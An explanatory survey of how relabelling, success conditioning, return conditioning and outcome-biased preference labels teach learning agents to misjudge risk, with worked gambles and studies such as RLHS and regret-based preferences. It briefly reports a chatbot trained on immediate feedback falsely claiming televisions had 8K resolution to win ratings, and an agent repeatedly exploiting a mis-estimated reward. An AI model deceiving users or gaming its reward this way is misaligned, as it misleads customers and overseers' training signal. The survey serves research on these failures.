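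Tool errors made up 25.4% of the failures on the tool-use tasks, against 4.2% on the web tasks, and Ding attributes the difference to unreliable remote services. If a service answers half the time, a run in which it answered shows how to get the information, but it doesn't show that relying on the service was wise. AgentHER's checks would not catch this problem. Two language models confirm that each run satisfies its new goal, and human raters agreed with them in at least 96% of the cases they reviewed, but neither check covered whether the same actions would work again. The simpler version of AgentHER's failure detector also discards runs that ended in tool errors, which removes some of the evidence that a service is unreliable.

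Ding also argues on theoretical grounds that, with a perfect judge, an ideal policy could have produced every relabelled run. This claim can fail where luck matters, because a run may reach its new goal through a gamble that an ideal policy would refuse.

Luck probably explains little of AgentHER's reported gain. The largest improvements came from incomplete runs and runs that broke one of the task's conditions, while runs with tool errors contributed only about 2 points. AgentHER also keeps some information about each miss, because part of its training teaches the model that the run fits the new goal better than the original one. The percentages in the ten-goal example don't carry over directly, because AgentHER trains the model to imitate runs instead of averaging their results into Q-values.

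Learning from Hindsight partly guards against luck by scoring a whole group of attempts against each new instruction. The robot attempts an instruction eight times. If at least two attempts fail, a vision-language model watches a video of one failure and writes an instruction that describes what the robot did. For example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl might have put a roll of tape there instead. The model then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, so attempts that didn't put the tape in the bowl count as failures. If eight random jumps at goal 7 all missed and the program relabelled one that had landed on goal 3, the other seven would mostly fail at goal 3 too, and the group's success rate would be about 22%. This is still more than twice the true rate, because the program chose the goal to fit one of the jumps, but it is far below the 100% it would get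 by relabelling that jump alone.

The vision-language model can also label a video as showing the robot doing nothing meaningful, which screens out accidental movements, but one video doesn't show whether a successful grasp was skilful or lucky. Xu and colleagues correct for the problem that Lanka and Wu identified, that the robot was following a different instruction when it acted. *Hindsight policy gradients* gives an exact correction, which multiplies one probability ratio for each step so far. Over a long run the product often shrank almost to zero, so Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step. Neither correction tests whether the robot got lucky, and Blier and Ollivier note that *Hindsight policy gradients* has a bias similar to HER's.

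RELACE leaves the goal and the reward unchanged. It compares the probability the model assigns to its own action before and after it is shown how the run ended, and gives a larger share of the run's reward to actions whose probability rises. A run that earned no reward still gets none, so RELACE never relabels a failure as a success.

With exact probabilities, this comparison would handle luck correctly. Suppose an agent pursuing goal 7 jumps half the time and aims half the time. It succeeds in 20% of its runs, and a quarter of those successes come from jumps. Among successful runs, the probability that the agent jumped is therefore 25% rather than 50%, a ratio of 0.5, and the probability that it aimed is 75% rather than 50%, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying each ratio by the overall success rate of 20% gives the true success rates, 10% for jumping and 30% for aiming.

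RELACE uses only the model's own scores, which Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe as practical stand-ins for the exact probabilities. If an agent opens a cupboard at random and finds the cup it needs, the model may score that choice much higher once it has seen the ending. RELACE also removes any negative credit for individual actions in a successful run. This protects useful actions from noise, but it would equally protect a bad gamble that happened to work.

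Running the agent again would be a more direct check. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the task for a failed run and then has the agent attempt the new task from the start. About half of the failed runs become successes. A jump that had landed on goal 3 by luck would pass such a test only 10% of the time. A failed rerun doesn't prove that the original run was lucky, since the agent might have done something different. But rerunning tests whether the outcome happens again, which changing the label doesn't.

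### Wrong odds or a taste for risk?

An agent that jumps when it could aim has misjudged the odds. Its attitude to risk can't explain the choice, because the ten-goal example has only two outcomes, success and failure. Any agent that prefers success should choose the action more likely to succeed, whatever the shape of its utility curve. Win-counting and amplified regret would not lead it to jump either. If the two actions' results are independent, 27% of the time aiming would succeed and jumping would fail, while the reverse would happen only 7% of the time, and the stakes are the same in both cases.

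A false belief about the odds and a preference for risk are hard to tell apart from behaviour when the alternative to a gamble is safe but slow. In Schramm and colleagues' grid, each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by 0.825, and the shortcut gets the robot through 25% of the time. A safe path that takes four more steps is worth 0.46 of the shortcut's full reward, while the shortcut is worth 0.25 of it on average. A robot trained mostly on successful crossings may take the shortcut because it believes that the shortcut nearly always works. A risk-seeking robot with the utility function u(x) = x² would take it while knowing the true odds, because the shortcut's expected utility is 0.25 and the safe path's is 0.46², or about 0.21.

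Their predictions would differ, however, because a risk-seeking robot that knew the odds would correctly expect to fail three times out of four. Schramm and colleagues compared the reward each agent expected with the reward it earned, and found that HER overestimated its reward in the grid. This is direct evidence of mistaken odds. Most language agents trained by imitation or GRPO have no Q-values to inspect, so researchers would have to ask them for probabilities or offer them gambles with stated odds.

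The error also mainly favours risky actions. An action that always reaches its goal has a success rate of 100% before and after relabelling, so its estimate cannot rise, but the estimate for a risky action can. Relabelling therefore pushes an agent towards the risky route when a safe one is available. More data of the same kind would not help, since a million runs stored in the same way would still put the jump's estimated success rate at 55%.

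## Does imitating successful runs make an agent gamble?

Imitating successful runs makes an agent gamble when "success" means reaching a score that the safe option cannot. If the safe option always reaches that score, imitation makes the agent too cautious. But when the true objective is yes-or-no, such as passing a set of tests, exact imitation never lowers the success rate, even if many runs succeed or fail by luck.

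### What the agent copies

Suppose an agent uses two tools equally often. One succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. Its developers collect 200 runs and keep the successes, which leaves 80 runs with the better tool and 40 with the worse one. An agent that copies these runs will use the better tool two-thirds of the time. A second round of collecting and copying raises this to 80%, and a third to 89%.

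Relabelling hides an action's failures by turning them into successes at other goals. Success conditioning throws the failures away, but the odds still show in how many runs of each kind survive. The exact rule follows from Bayes' theorem, and in Russo's notation it is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀ is the old policy and π₊ is the new one. Q(s, a) is the chance that a run succeeds after the agent takes action a in situation s, and V(s) is the chance that it succeeds before the agent chooses an action. An action's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times its chance of success. An action the old policy never took still has probability zero.

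Rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning applies this rule directly, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train language agents. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, kept only the runs that passed every test, and fine-tuned another model on the 40,820 that remained. Here, the old policy in the formula is Kimi K3's.

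Return-conditioned models keep all the runs and select among them later. The best known is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It learns to predict each action from the situation and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come in that run (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). To use the model, an operator enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. If the operator requests 100 points, the model acts as the agent did in runs that earned 100. Simpler neural networks trained the same way do about as well on standard benchmarks, so any problem with this approach is unlikely to come from the transformer.

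### A target that a gamble can also hit

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* how return conditioning fails when outcomes are random. In their simplest environment, an agent chooses once among three actions. One always gains 1 point. The other two are gambles that lose an average of 2.5 and 5 points. The milder gamble gains 1 point half the time and loses an average of 6 points the other half. The training data come from an agent that picks each action a third of the time.

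Two-thirds of the runs that paid exactly 1 used the safe action, and the other third used the milder gamble. A model that conditions on a reward of 1 copies those proportions, so its expected return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The safe action alone would earn 1. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Trained models performed roughly as the calculation predicts. The Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, even with the best target the researchers could find. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the average return of each action, averaged the full 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won 57% of its games and conservative Q-learning won 70%. The Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them.

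Yet the agent that produced the gambling data averaged −2.17, so copying the runs that returned 1 removed most of the average loss. If developers collected new runs from the updated agent and conditioned on a return of 1 again, its expected return would rise to 0.3, and after another round to 0.61. Paster and colleagues showed that one round of imitation can leave an agent far short of the best policy and of the return the operator asked for, but not that it makes the agent worse than before.

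### Averaging away the luck

The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of similar runs. It has three phases:

1. One neural network sorts the runs into clusters. Another tries to predict what the environment will do next from the history of the run and its cluster label. Training pushes the first network towards labels that show how the agent behaved but don't help the second network predict luck.
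2. The program calculates the average return in each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict the agent's action from the situation and the cluster's average return.

In the gambling environment, all runs of the milder gamble can go in one cluster with the label −2.5, whether they won or lost. Only runs of the safe action then have the label 1, so asking for 1 always produces the safe action. ESPER earned the full 1 in this environment and won 81% of its games of 2048.

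A theorem explains why this works. With unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole run, a return-conditioned agent can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run hit the target gives no extra information about how chance events in the environment turned out. A reward of 1 doesn't meet this condition because it reveals that the gamble won, but a cluster's average return does if the clustering has worked. In the gambling environment, agents did worse when their labels contained information about chance outcomes.

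ESPER still depends on learning a reasonable model of the environment, and its results vary with the clusters it finds. A later method, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025), also relabels runs to make Decision Transformers more reliable, this time in competitive games with random events.

A little randomness in the environment need not distort an agent's behaviour much. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a family of methods that includes Decision Transformers trained on their own new runs. It proves that the policies and values these methods produce change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random. An agent whose tools almost never fail should therefore learn nearly the same behaviour as one whose tools never fail.

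### Why copying true successes is safe

Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. For a single choice, the proof takes one line. Leaving out s, the new policy's success rate is

Σ π₊(a) Q(a) = Σ π₀(a) Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q) / V

where Var(Q) is the variance of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often the old policy takes each action. A variance cannot be negative, so the success rate cannot fall. Luck doesn't break the argument, because Q already averages over it. Russo extends the result to runs with many steps, where the chance of success does not fall from any situation the agent may reach.

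The same formula shows that the method achieves little when the choice of action has little effect on success. Dividing the gain by V gives the relative improvement, Var(Q) / V², which Russo calls the action-influence. Russo also proves that it equals the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the old and new policies, which is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities. In a run with many steps, the identity applies to the expected gain from changing one decision.

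Russo's example is a choice between two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that starts by pulling them equally often will pull them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time after one round of imitating its successful runs. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the way to the better arm's 0.505. The relative improvement, the action-influence and the change in policy all equal 0.0001. The agent would need about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99% of the time.

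Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem, meaning that it maximizes the estimated improvement while limiting how far the policy may move. The limit is needed because the estimates come from the old policy's runs and become unreliable far from it. The χ² divergence measures the distance, so shifting probability towards actions the old policy rarely took counts as a larger move. The action-influence sets the limit, so the developers do not choose it.

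Russo calls the failure in the slot-machine example "over-conservatism", which here means staying close to the old policy, not avoiding risk. If the old policy gambles in nearly every run and the options succeed about equally often, the new policy will gamble nearly as often.

The method can also change an agent's behavior sharply. Suppose an agent chooses gamble A, which usually pays 12, in 1% of its runs and a sure 10 in the rest. If its developers train it only on the runs that paid at least 12, it will choose A every time after one round.

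The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that fits the successful runs perfectly. In practice, a model learns mainly from the situations that occur in those runs, including ones it reached by luck, so it may see few examples of how to recover from bad luck. Russo shows that this mismatch disappears when each action has a fixed result, as in writing text. Agents that use tools can still face it, because similar runs may meet different tool failures, rate limits or grading errors (Sakib, 2026, *Luck Is Not Skill*).

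### The bar decides whether the agent gambles

Most scores can take more than two values, so developers often count a run as successful if its score exceeds a threshold. Russo's guarantee then covers the chance of exceeding the threshold, but the average score can still fall.

Take an agent that chooses equally often between a sure 10 and one of the four gambles from the running example. The table shows how often it gambles after one round of imitation, depending on which runs its developers keep:

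| Gamble | Correct choice | Keep 10 or more | Keep 12 or more | Keep the best half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 (90%) or −40 (10%) | Sure 10 | 47% | 100% | 90% |
| B: 150 (10%) or 8 (90%) | B | 9% | 100% | 10% |
| C: 150 (1%) or 8 (99%) | Sure 10 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| D: 12 (99%) or −100 (1%) | D | 49.7% | 100% | 99% |

With a bar of 12, the sure 10 never succeeds, so every successful run is a gamble. The agent takes A although it averages only 6.8 points, because a loss of 40 and a sure 10 both count as failures. With a bar of 10, the sure option always succeeds and makes up 91% of the successful runs in the mix with B, so the agent learns to refuse B even though it is worth 22.2 points. Repeating the process with this bar would eventually make the agent refuse all four gambles.

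No fixed bar gets all four right. The sure 10 always clears a bar of 10 or less, so such a bar can never favour a gamble, but it never clears a higher one, so a bar between 10 and 12 will always favour a gamble.

If training keeps the best half of the runs, the cutoff depends on the other results. An agent that starts out choosing a gamble and the sure 10 equally often will learn to choose the gamble with a probability equal to its chance of beating 10. It therefore makes the same two mistakes as an agent that counts wins, taking A and refusing B. Keeping only the best 0.5% would make it take C as well, since C would have paid 150 in all of those runs.

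*Follow the Winners* (2026) defines a "risk offset" to measure such effects: the sure score that a training method treats as equal to a gamble, minus the gamble's average score. A positive offset means the method favours the gamble. The best-half rule values these gambles as win-counting does, so its offset is +5.2 for A and −14.2 for B.

### The same effect in a driving simulation

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports both mistakes in one simple driving task. A simulated car follows another for ten seconds, earning points for distance and losing 100 if it crashes. The car in front brakes hard at the last moment half the time and speeds away the other half, and the follower cannot tell in advance which it will do.

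| Return requested from the Decision Transformer | Runs without a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the data | 50% | 28.5 |
| Average of the best controller | 100% | 68.9 |
| Tuned by hand | 100% | 73.4 |

The best controller in the training data had an average return of 78.6. When the researchers set the target return to the highest value, the car crashed every time the leader braked. With the target set to the best controller's average, the car never crashed but failed to take full advantage when the leader sped away. Even the best target they found fell short, and they considered its value quite arbitrary.

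The danger was less clear in a more realistic town simulator. There, the Decision Transformer with the highest target completed 92% of its routes, compared with 95% for plain imitation, but its results varied too much between training runs to tell which was better. On a harder set of routes, the Decision Transformer had a higher average driving score than plain imitation, 63 compared with 52.

Despite this risk, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that operators generally set the initial target above the highest return theoretically possible, and that targets that are too high or too low both reduce performance. According to Rawat's survey, the general problem in random environments is that asking for a high return selects actions with good best-case results, even when their average results are poor.

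Villaflor and colleagues corrected the optimism by learning separate models of the driver and the traffic. Their program then chose the plan whose worst predicted outcome was best. It averaged 78.5 in the simple task, almost matching the best controller. But this rule is very cautious. It would always choose the sure 10 over each of the four gambles, because every gamble can pay less.

### Keeping the size of the score

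Russo describes a way to turn scores into successes without changing the objective. Developers rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1, then label each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. For payoffs from −100 to 150, a sure 10 becomes 0.44, so 44% of those runs count as successes. The success rate is 48.9% for gamble B and 42.7% for gamble A. The success rates now rank the options by expected value, and the guarantee applies to the average score.

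The drawback is that learning is slow. Starting from an even mix, one round raises the probability of B only to 52.6% and lowers that of A to 49.3%. B takes 21 rounds to pass 90%, and D, which is worth only 0.88 points more than the sure 10, takes 276. With the bar of 12, the agent learns to choose B in a single round, but it also learns to choose A.

Russo proves that the effect of a threshold, relative to these faithful labels, depends on how much more sharply it separates the actions and on the correlation between its ranking of them and the true objective's. With B and the sure 10, the threshold of 12 ranks the options correctly, and the agent gains 19 times as many points in the first round as it would with the faithful labels. With A, the threshold ranks the options the wrong way round, and the agent loses 1.6 points on average, about 68 times what it would have gained with the faithful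 labels.

Thresholds can therefore be useful when the best action is also reliable. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot-machine arms. One averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, and their payoffs are often near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds pick out the good arm and improve the average payoff much faster than faithful labels do. As the threshold rises further, it starts to select the most volatile of the poor arms, and the average payoff eventually falls below the old policy's.

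Some training pipelines include other checks that might catch lucky runs. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, samples four attempts at each question and favours questions on which the surviving attempts agree, to guard against a "lucky guess". A similar rule that required four wins in a row would exclude almost every bet with a one-in-ten chance of winning. But gamble A would pass about two-thirds of the time, because it usually wins.

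Judging individual steps could recover good decisions that ended badly. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a second language model reviews failed runs and marks the steps worth copying. The researchers checked 20 failed runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. If the reviewing model can recognise a sensible choice that had an unlucky result, this method restores some of the good decisions that success conditioning discards. It would also have to review successful runs to remove lucky gambles.

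### When only the best attempt counts

Favouring a volatile option can be reasonable when developers run a model several times and use only the highest-scoring result. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that performance under this rule depends strongly on the upper part of the reward distribution, so two models with the same average reward can perform very differently.

Two attempts are enough to change which of the four gambles are worth taking. The better of two tries at A averages 11.5 points, and the better of two tries at C averages 10.8. Both averages beat the sure 10, although the average of a single try at either gamble does not. If the designers' objective is the better of two results, an agent that takes A and C has learned the right attitude to risk. This holds only when the worse attempt can be thrown away, as with a draft answer, and not when both results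 count, as with two orders placed in a market.

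## What do judges reward when they compare answers after seeing the results?

Judges who compare answers after seeing the results partly reward luck. Whether this distorts an agent's attitude to risk depends on how training uses their verdicts. The luck can average out if training treats each verdict as a judgement of the result the judge saw. But if training treats it as a judgement of the choice behind that result, the agent learns to favour options that usually come out ahead, even if they occasionally lose a great deal.

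### How pairwise preferences become a reward

In preference training, a person or a language model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then need a rule that connects these labels to a numerical reward. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model, the probability that a judge prefers the first answer is

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

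Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%.

Developers usually fit a reward model to the labels. This neural network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. RL then trains the policy to produce answers with high fitted reward, with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as.

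Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. In the form that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give in *RLHS*, it writes the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term cancels when two answers share a prompt. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, so training directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

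In both methods, the reward depends on the prompt and the answer. If a model recommends a share and its price then rises, the rise can affect the reward only through the judge's label, unless the developers add the price rise to the text.

### Outcome bias

People tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. The classic evidence for this outcome bias comes from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

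Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Success also raised the ratings by an average of 0.48 when the patient made the decision, so a suspicion that physicians know more than they reveal can't fully explain the bias.

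Baron and Hershey also asked people to judge choices between monetary gambles. People rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the rejected gamble turned out badly than when it turned out well. In effect, they judged the decision by how much regret its outcome might cause. Yet those who were asked whether outcomes should count said they should not.

Larger studies have found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated the medical experiment with 692 people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included the heart operation and found average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. The survey seems to have described the failed operation as the safer one, with a death rate of 2%, compared with 8% for the successful one. If so, people gave the better decision the lower rating.

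Outcome bias persists even when money is at stake. In an experiment with real incentives, reported in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), some participants judged how much effort others had made. Luck affected their judgements even though they could see the effort perfectly. Letting judges choose whether to learn about luck didn't help, because they did not avoid the information that biased them. Giving the judgement to independent third parties didn't help either, which is discouraging for AI training because hired labellers are also third parties.

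An experiment in Loewenfeld (2025), *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, comes closer to the gambles in the running example. An agent chooses between two lotteries for a principal, who sees what both paid and then decides whether to award a bonus. One lottery is clearly better but usually pays less than the other. For example, the better lottery pays 12, 22 or 32 in three equally likely states, while the other pays 20, 30 or 10 in those same states. Loewenfeld predicts that outcome bias can lead principals to reward the worse choice in such cases.

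### Gamble A wins 79% of the labels

The Bradley-Terry model shows what an AI agent would learn from judges like these. Suppose one of the agent's answers takes a gamble and the other takes a sure 10 points. The judge sees how many points each one earned and prefers the gamble with probability σ(the gamble's points − 10).

Gamble A pays 12 nine times in ten. It then leads by 2 points, and the judge prefers it 88% of the time. Otherwise it pays −40, and the judge almost never prefers it. Gamble A therefore wins 0.9 × 0.88 = 79% of the labels. Gamble B pays 150 one time in ten, and then it always wins. The rest of the time it pays 8 and wins 12% of the labels. Overall, it wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 21% of the labels.

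A reward model that takes only the choice as input has to fit these percentages with a single reward for each gamble. The table lists these rewards on a scale where the sure 10 has a reward of 10.

| Gamble | Expected value | Labels won against the sure 10 | Reward fitted to the choice | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 79% | 11.3 | A (wrong) |
| B | 22.2 | 21% | 8.7 | Sure 10 (wrong) |
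| C | 9.42 | 13% | 8.1 | Sure 10 |
| D | 10.88 | 87% | 11.9 | D |

These are the choices of a win-counting agent, because once one result is clearly better, making it better still hardly changes the label.

DPO makes the same mistakes. If the starting model picks each option half the time and β is 1, the trained model takes A 79% of the time and B 21% of the time. With β at 0.1, it takes A almost always and B almost never. If it were trained on the true expected values with β at 1, it would take A about 4% of the time and B nearly always.

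Judges who were less sensitive to differences between results would teach the agent better. Suppose they prefer the gamble with probability σ(difference / 10), so they react only a tenth as strongly to each point. They then prefer A in 49.6% of comparisons and B in 50.5%, and the fitted rewards rank all four gambles correctly against the sure 10. This works because σ is almost a straight line near zero, so small differences count nearly in proportion to their size. But developers would need tens of thousands of labels to tell 49.6% from an even split.

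### Crediting the result instead of the choice

The same labels can produce the right behavior if the reward model also takes the result as input. When the judge compares 12 points with 10 and prefers 12 in 88% of cases, the model learns to give 12 a reward 2 higher than 10. It learns a reward for −40 from separate comparisons. During RL, the agent tries gamble A many times and receives the reward for 12 in nine tenths of the runs and the reward for −40 in the rest. The average is 6.8, which is less than 10, so the agent learns to turn the gamble down.

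Fitting a reward to each result and then averaging over luck preserves the size of the loss. Averaging the labels first discards it, because σ has already turned every large difference into a number close to 0 or 1.

Large losses are hard to measure in practice. Under the model, a judge would prefer −40 to 10 about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, so comparing the two directly would show that −40 is much worse, but not how much worse. To estimate the difference, developers could collect comparisons between closer results, such as −40 and −39, or assume, for example, that reward rises in proportion to points.

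Knox and colleagues use a similar problem to prove that comparisons of results can fail to identify the best action. In their example, a safe action yields a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who always prefers the higher reward will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so even unlimited labels of this kind cannot show which action is better. Some randomness in the labels helps, because how often judges disagree indicates how far apart two results are.

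### What simulated hindsight fixed

Chatbots can also mislead judges who don't see results. Liang and colleagues studied chatbots that advise customers. Judges who compare conversations right after they end have to guess how a purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. One chatbot trained on such comparisons falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

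In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the judge sees a likely consequence of each conversation before saying which of two was better. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. During training, another language model played both the customer and the judge.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who each shopped for one item. A purchase scored −1 if the item lacked the required feature. Otherwise it scored up to 1, with the full score for the cheapest suitable item. Buying nothing scored 0.

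| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, but the one trained on immediate feedback led them to make worse purchases. Hindsight improved training here because the feedback was based on a fact about the product instead of a guess that the chatbot could manipulate.

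The improvement did not require an accurate simulator. In a separate test with Llama-2-7B, immediate feedback led to an average purchase score of −0.71. Hindsight simulated by a much larger model raised the score to 0.18, and hindsight simulated by the small chatbot model itself raised it to 0.12. The simulator's mistakes do less harm than the judge's because the chatbot's answers don't influence them.

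We can learn little about gambling from these results, because luck played almost no part in the tasks. A television either has 8K resolution or does not, so simulating the purchase again would give much the same result. But the method could reward lucky advice about an investment or an unreliable supplier. RLHS simulates one course of events before each request for feedback. It draws new ones throughout training, but this doesn't remove the distortion if the judge only picks a winner each time, because the 79% for gamble A is already an average over unlimited draws.

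Showing the judge several consequences at once would help. If the judge compared the average of ten simulated results with the sure 10, A would win 32% of the labels, B 69%, C 20% and D 80%, so most labels would be correct in all four cases. But this requires a simulator with roughly the right odds, and ten draws would still miss a one-in-a-hundred event about 90% of the time.

Hindsight can also be incomplete. In the human study, people who bought an item learned whether it met their needs, but those who bought nothing learned nothing more. A chatbot that talked a customer out of a good purchase would therefore escape blame, and training on such feedback could make it too cautious. Liang and colleagues report a related failure in training, in which a chatbot recommended one suitable dishwasher without mentioning a cheaper one that also met the customer's needs. They suggest this happened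 because the hindsight did not cover the items the customer had not bought.

### Judging the decision by its expected value

Another solution is for judges to compare decisions. Knox and colleagues propose a model in which preferences depend on decision regret, added up over every step in the piece of behaviour under review:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the expected total reward if it also chooses the best action now. The model then puts regret into the same curve as before:

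P(first preferred) = σ(regret of second − regret of first)

Taking gamble A has a decision regret of 10 − 6.8 = 3.2, and taking the sure 10 has none. The judge therefore prefers A only 4% of the time, whether the gamble won or lost. It prefers B more than 99.9% of the time, C 36% and D 71%. A reward fitted to these choices ranks every gamble correctly, because Q* averages over the possible outcomes before σ compresses the differences.

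Knox and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited labels of this kind can identify all the optimal policies. In their prize example, the judge prefers the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, so the labels now differ between the two cases even if the judge never makes a random error.

To test whether people judge this way, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The participants learned how much each type of road, obstacle and destination was worth, then watched pairs of short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid. The regret model predicted their preferences better than the usual assumption that people prefer the route that collected more reward. On average, it assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice people made, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained on small samples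 of the preferences, the regret model also led to a near-optimal policy more often than the usual model.

This evidence shows that people care about where a route leads as well as what it has earned so far. Every move in the task had a fixed result, so a good decision was always one that led to good prospects. The evidence therefore does not show whether people can ignore luck.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran a small test involving luck. They added tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. Entering one was sensible only when the van was far from its destination. One group of ten people answered the question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and another answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question about decision-making did not reliably move people towards decision regret.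 A third question, about which path people would prefer to start with, did, although the researchers had designed it to make people consider where the van ended up.

Stronger interventions worked in the version without luck. People who saw each route's regret on the screen followed it more closely, even though nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate regret also worked, but the effect did not carry over to a new game with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the calculation and then a second game was too tiring. They also suggest collecting comparisons of both results and decisions. People could then label winning a lottery as better than losing it and still label buying the ticket as a mistake.

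### What a judge has to know

A judge who compares answers by decision regret has to know gamble A's payoffs and their odds, and that a sure 10 was available. For a longer task, the judge also needs to know how well the agent could have done after each step. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely where people lack expertise. Displaying the regret on screen avoids this problem, but developers can do that only if they already know the true reward, and then they have little need for the labels.

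Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are legitimate evidence about a decision when the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks. If an agent chose a tool after reading its error log and the judge hasn't seen the log, a failure is some reason to think that the log contained a warning, so the judge can reasonably rate the decision lower. Once the judge has read the log too, lowering the rating because of the failure is a bias.

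Knowing the outcome can also distort a judge's view of the odds. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely others would have thought that ending was. A judge who saw gamble A lose might sincerely estimate the chance of loss at 30% and calculate too much regret. Asking the judge to estimate the odds before seeing the result would reduce this risk. The judge could then use the result to check facts, such as whether the chatbot had lied about the television.

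Judging results avoids most of these demands. A judge who only has to say whether 12 points are better than −40 doesn't need to know the odds, because the agent will learn them during RL by trying the gamble repeatedly. This suits tasks an agent can repeat often. Judging decisions is more useful when each attempt uses a lot of resources, if somebody knows the odds.

### Reading ordinary labels as regret

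Developers may already be training on decision regret without meaning to. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study the case where judges compare decisions but developers assume the judges are comparing rewards. The fitted "reward" is then each action's regret with a minus sign, so the best action scores 0 and every other action scores below 0. Gamble A scores −3.2 and the sure 10 scores 0.

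Maximising these scores leads to the same optimal policies as maximising the true reward, but estimation errors can change this. If the best action in some situation scores slightly above 0 by mistake, an agent that can return to that situation may do so repeatedly to collect the extra reward.

Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds the regret interpretation into a method similar to DPO. It calculates regret at a given point in an answer as the value of following the best policy from there, minus the value of the step taken. To value that step, RePO assumes that the model that wrote the answer also finishes it, whereas the earlier regret model assumed that an optimal agent would take over.

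Kim and colleagues prove that this regret has two parts. The first is the same comparison of probabilities that DPO uses. The second measures how far the model that wrote the answer would depart from the best policy in the steps that follow. Calculating the second part exactly would require generating many continuations from every point, so RePO estimates it from the one continuation in the data. RePO also needs the probabilities that the original model assigned to the words it generated. When these aren't available, a simpler version treats the answer as the only one that model could have written.

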